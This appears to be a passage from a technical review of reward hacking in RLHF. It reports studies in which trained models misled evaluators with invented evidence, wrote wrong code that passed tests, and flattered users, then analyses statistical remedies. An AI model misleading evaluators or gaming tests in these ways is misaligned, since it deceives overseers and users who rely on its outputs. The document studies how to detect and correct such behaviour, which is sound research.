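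For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to human evaluations of such arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. The right-hand column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
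|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from evaluations of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the added approval was undeserved. The evaluators spent as much time as before, or slightly more. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, while wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correct answers instead of a proxy for approval, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

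In the story task, evaluators chose between a right and a wrong answer, so the figures are directly relevant to the median assumption. Before training, evaluators chose the wrong answer less than half the time when the model argued for it. After training, they chose it 65 or 70 percent of the time, as we would expect from false appeal. Approval of wrong programs stayed just below half, which extra noise could also explain. These figures are averages, so they may combine outputs that fooled almost everyone with others that fooled few.

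Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review of the original code. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), which removed the information needed for the answer in about 86 to 88 percent of examples. The reward model was given none of the story, so the language model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward only arguments that sounded right. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that limited information was part of the design.

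Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Arena reward, using the full story, a newer model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, but had stayed near 50 percent in the original. When they went back to the incomplete story and kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. The original judgments still show that such outputs can lead a majority of people to reject the right answer, but are weak evidence of how often a well-built training process produces such outputs.

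Later studies support parts of the mechanism but don't repeat the whole experiment. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

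Annotators can also be wrong about things outside the response. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, but a policy trained on that choice may drive off the cliff. In their human study, changing what participants believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. If all annotators share such a mistaken belief, it affects their comparisons as if the risky option looked better than it is.

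Sometimes the text of a response contains no evidence of a difference that affects its true reward. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), nine raters who saw only a model's text could not reliably tell whether it had read files one at a time, as it promised, or all at once. If two responses have identical text, annotators perceive equal rewards however much the true rewards differ. The developer then needs a record of the model's actions, because more judgments of the text cannot help.

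Replacing people with language models may introduce other errors. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and used each version to judge pairs of short stories. Training on preferences made the judges more sensitive to length and display order. When asked which text was more creative, the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order.

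### Special regressors and instruments

Econometricians have methods for choices in which a hidden influence is related to the features. Arthur Lewbel introduced one of them, the special regressor method, in 2000, and *Simple Estimators for Binary Choice Models With Endogenous Regressors* (Dong and Lewbel, 2012) simplifies it. The method requires a variable *v* that adds to the reward difference with a known sign, is independent of the hidden error given the other variables, and varies continuously over a wide range.

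A developer could create such a variable by offering annotators a random bonus for choosing the first response, or a penalty when *v* is negative. Let *v* be its value to the annotator in units of reward, *f* its density, and *y* equal to 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. For each comparison, the analyst computes

$$T=\frac{y-\mathbf 1\{v\ge 0\}}{f(v)} .$$

Let *s* be the perceived advantage of the first response before the bonus, including noise. The annotator chooses it when *s* + *v* ≥ 0, so averaging over bonuses gives

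$$E[T\mid s]=\int\big(\mathbf 1\{s+v\ge 0\}-\mathbf 1\{v\ge 0\}\big)\,dv=s .$$

The two indicators differ only when *v* lies between −*s* and 0, an interval of length |*s*|. The average of *T* is therefore the average perceived advantage, whatever the shape of the noise. In the false-appeal example, this average would be −0.5 for the honest response. The method measures how much better the hacked response looks, but it doesn't remove the false appeal.

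Removing this bias requires an instrument, a variable that changes the features without changing the misperception. Suppose the true weight on accuracy is 2, and hacked responses are less accurate and more persuasive, so that each point of natural accuracy advantage comes with 1.5 points less false appeal. The developer also adds or corrects factual errors at random, and these edits account for half the variance in the accuracy gap. An ordinary regression of *T* on the accuracy gap gives a weight of 2 − 1.5 × ½ = 1.25. Dividing the covariance of *T* with the edits by the covariance of the accuracy gap with the edits gives the true weight, because the edits are unrelated to the natural differences in persuasiveness.

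The calculation assumes that annotators notice the edits. If they notice only 60 percent of the added or corrected errors, the estimated weight is 1.2. An instrument has to change perceived and true reward by the same amount, which is hardest to arrange for misleading outputs.

The special regressor also needs bonuses large enough to overturn almost any judgment. If the bonuses in the false-appeal example are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the estimated advantage of the honest response is −0.23 instead of −0.50. A range of −3 to 3 gives −0.45, and −6 to 6 gives nearly −0.50. In simulations, Bontemps and Nauges (2017, *Endogenous Variables in Binary Choice Models*) also found that wide support is crucial. Dong and Lewbel note that the error is small if the noise has thin or nearly symmetric tails. Even with enough support, rare bonuses have a small *f*(*v*) and so a large influence on the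 average. Khan and Tamer (2010, *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*) show that such estimators converge more slowly than the root-*n* rate unless strong support conditions hold.

Hong and Tamer (2003), in *Endogenous binary choice model with median restrictions*, avoid the special regressor by assuming that the hidden error has median zero for every value of the instruments, rather than of the features, and give conditions under which this identifies the weights. But Shaikh and Vytlacil (2008), in *Endogenous binary choice models with median restrictions*, show that in a special case the main condition essentially requires the instrument to determine the problematic feature exactly for part of the data. Random edits to a response that is already more or less accurate don't determine the feature exactly.

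Hoderlein (2009), in *Endogenous semiparametric binary choice models with heteroscedasticity*, adds a control function. To build one, the analyst usually predicts the feature from the instrument and includes the prediction error as another variable, assuming that it captures the link between the feature and the hidden error. The control function restores identification under a median restriction, but the developer still has to find a valid instrument.

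### Verified labels and penalties

The most direct remedy is to have some comparisons checked by people with more time, better tools or the correct answer. If these experts are not misled by the false appeal and judge with ordinary noise, they prefer the honest response 73 percent of the time. About 18 expert labels are then enough to recover an ordering that ordinary labels cannot recover in any quantity. In the example where length has a false appeal, 1,000 verified comparisons would give an estimate near 400 words with a typical error of about 15, while a much larger unverified dataset would converge to 667 words.

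If a hack appears in only 1 percent of pairs, the developer has to verify about 1,800 random pairs to include 18 examples. Concentrating on the current policy's highest-scoring outputs finds hacks sooner and also addresses the loss of support. The analyst then has to correct for the uneven selection when estimating a reward for all pairs. For instance, if experts check every high-scoring pair but only one in 50 of the others, each of the others they check should count 50 times.

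A developer who can recognise a misperception can also subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the trained policy that stops sycophancy from increasing. It amounts to a penalty on responses that agree with a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \tau\log\frac{E\big[e^{r/\tau}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{E\big[e^{r/\tau}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}\right\},$$

where both averages are over the reference policy's responses. If agreeing responses score exactly 0.5 higher than correcting ones, the penalty is 0.5. The remedy requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit its errors. It also only prevents an increase, so any sycophancy in the reference policy remains.

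### Trimmed likelihood

If only a small share *e* of labels is misleading, an analyst might try to discard them. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, estimate the reward from the share 1 − *e* of comparisons that the model fits best. Starting from initial reward weights, their algorithm keeps the comparisons with the highest likelihood, refits the weights to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It may not find the best solution.

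The method assumes a logistic link and a known upper limit *e* on the share of corrupted comparisons. More data does not eliminate the resulting policy's loss from these comparisons. When the data cover all feature directions well, the bound on this loss is nearly proportional to *e*. Under weaker coverage conditions, the bound grows with the square root or fourth root of *e*.

Trimming works best when the misleading comparisons are rare and resemble many honest ones. The honest comparisons then determine the weights, so the misleading labels get low probability under the fitted model. Trimming can increase the error when most labels for a type of pair are wrong. Among 100 comparisons of the hacked and honest responses, about 62 favour the hacked one. Discarding the ten least likely labels removes ten correct ones and raises the hacked response's share to 69 percent.

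### Worst-case bounds

A more cautious analyst can ask which orderings would survive any pattern of bad labels. Suppose a share *e* of the labels for a pair is arbitrary, and which labels are bad has nothing to do with what the annotator would otherwise have chosen. Let *p* be the first response's win rate among the remaining labels and *a* its unknown win rate among the arbitrary ones. The observed win rate is

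$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,a,\qquad 0\le a\le 1,$$

which implies

$$\frac{q-e}{1-e}\ \le\ p\ \le\ \frac{q}{1-e} .$$

The first response is certainly better if the lower limit exceeds one half, which requires *q* > ½ + *e*/2, and certainly worse if the upper limit is below one half, which requires *q* < ½ − *e*/2. At any other win rate *q*, the labels don't determine which response is better. If 10 percent of labels are arbitrary, a response must win more than 55 percent of comparisons to be certainly better.

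The margin doubles if an attacker can inspect the labels before changing them, as Mandal and colleagues allow. The attacker could then change only labels that favour the better response, lowering its win rate by as much as *e*. If *e* is 10 percent, the better response would need a win rate above 60 percent to stay ahead. Bad labels that fall at random do less damage because some of them would have favoured the worse response anyway.

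These bounds protect against responses that look better than they are, but only by giving up some correct conclusions. To avoid declaring the hacked response better when it wins 62 percent of comparisons, the analyst has to allow for at least 24.5 percent arbitrary labels in the random case. But when the honest response wins 55 percent under extra noise, allowing for just 10 percent is enough to prevent the analyst from concluding which response is better.

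With linear rewards, the bounds give a range for a trade-off instead of an exact value. Suppose the labels are actually clean and logistic, and annotators compare pairs in which one response is one point more accurate but longer. An analyst who allows for 10 percent random bad labels can use only majorities above 55 percent. Even with unlimited data on such pairs, the analyst can conclude only that a point of accuracy is worth between 360 and 440 words. Allowing for 25 percent bad labels widens the range to about 298 to 502 words.

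The share *e* must apply to the pairs being compared, not just to the dataset as a whole. If 5 percent of all labels are bad but they all fall on the 10 percent of pairs with a hacked response, half the labels for those pairs are bad. The winner then needs more than 75 percent of the labels in the random case, and even a unanimous vote would not settle the order against an attacker who can see the labels.
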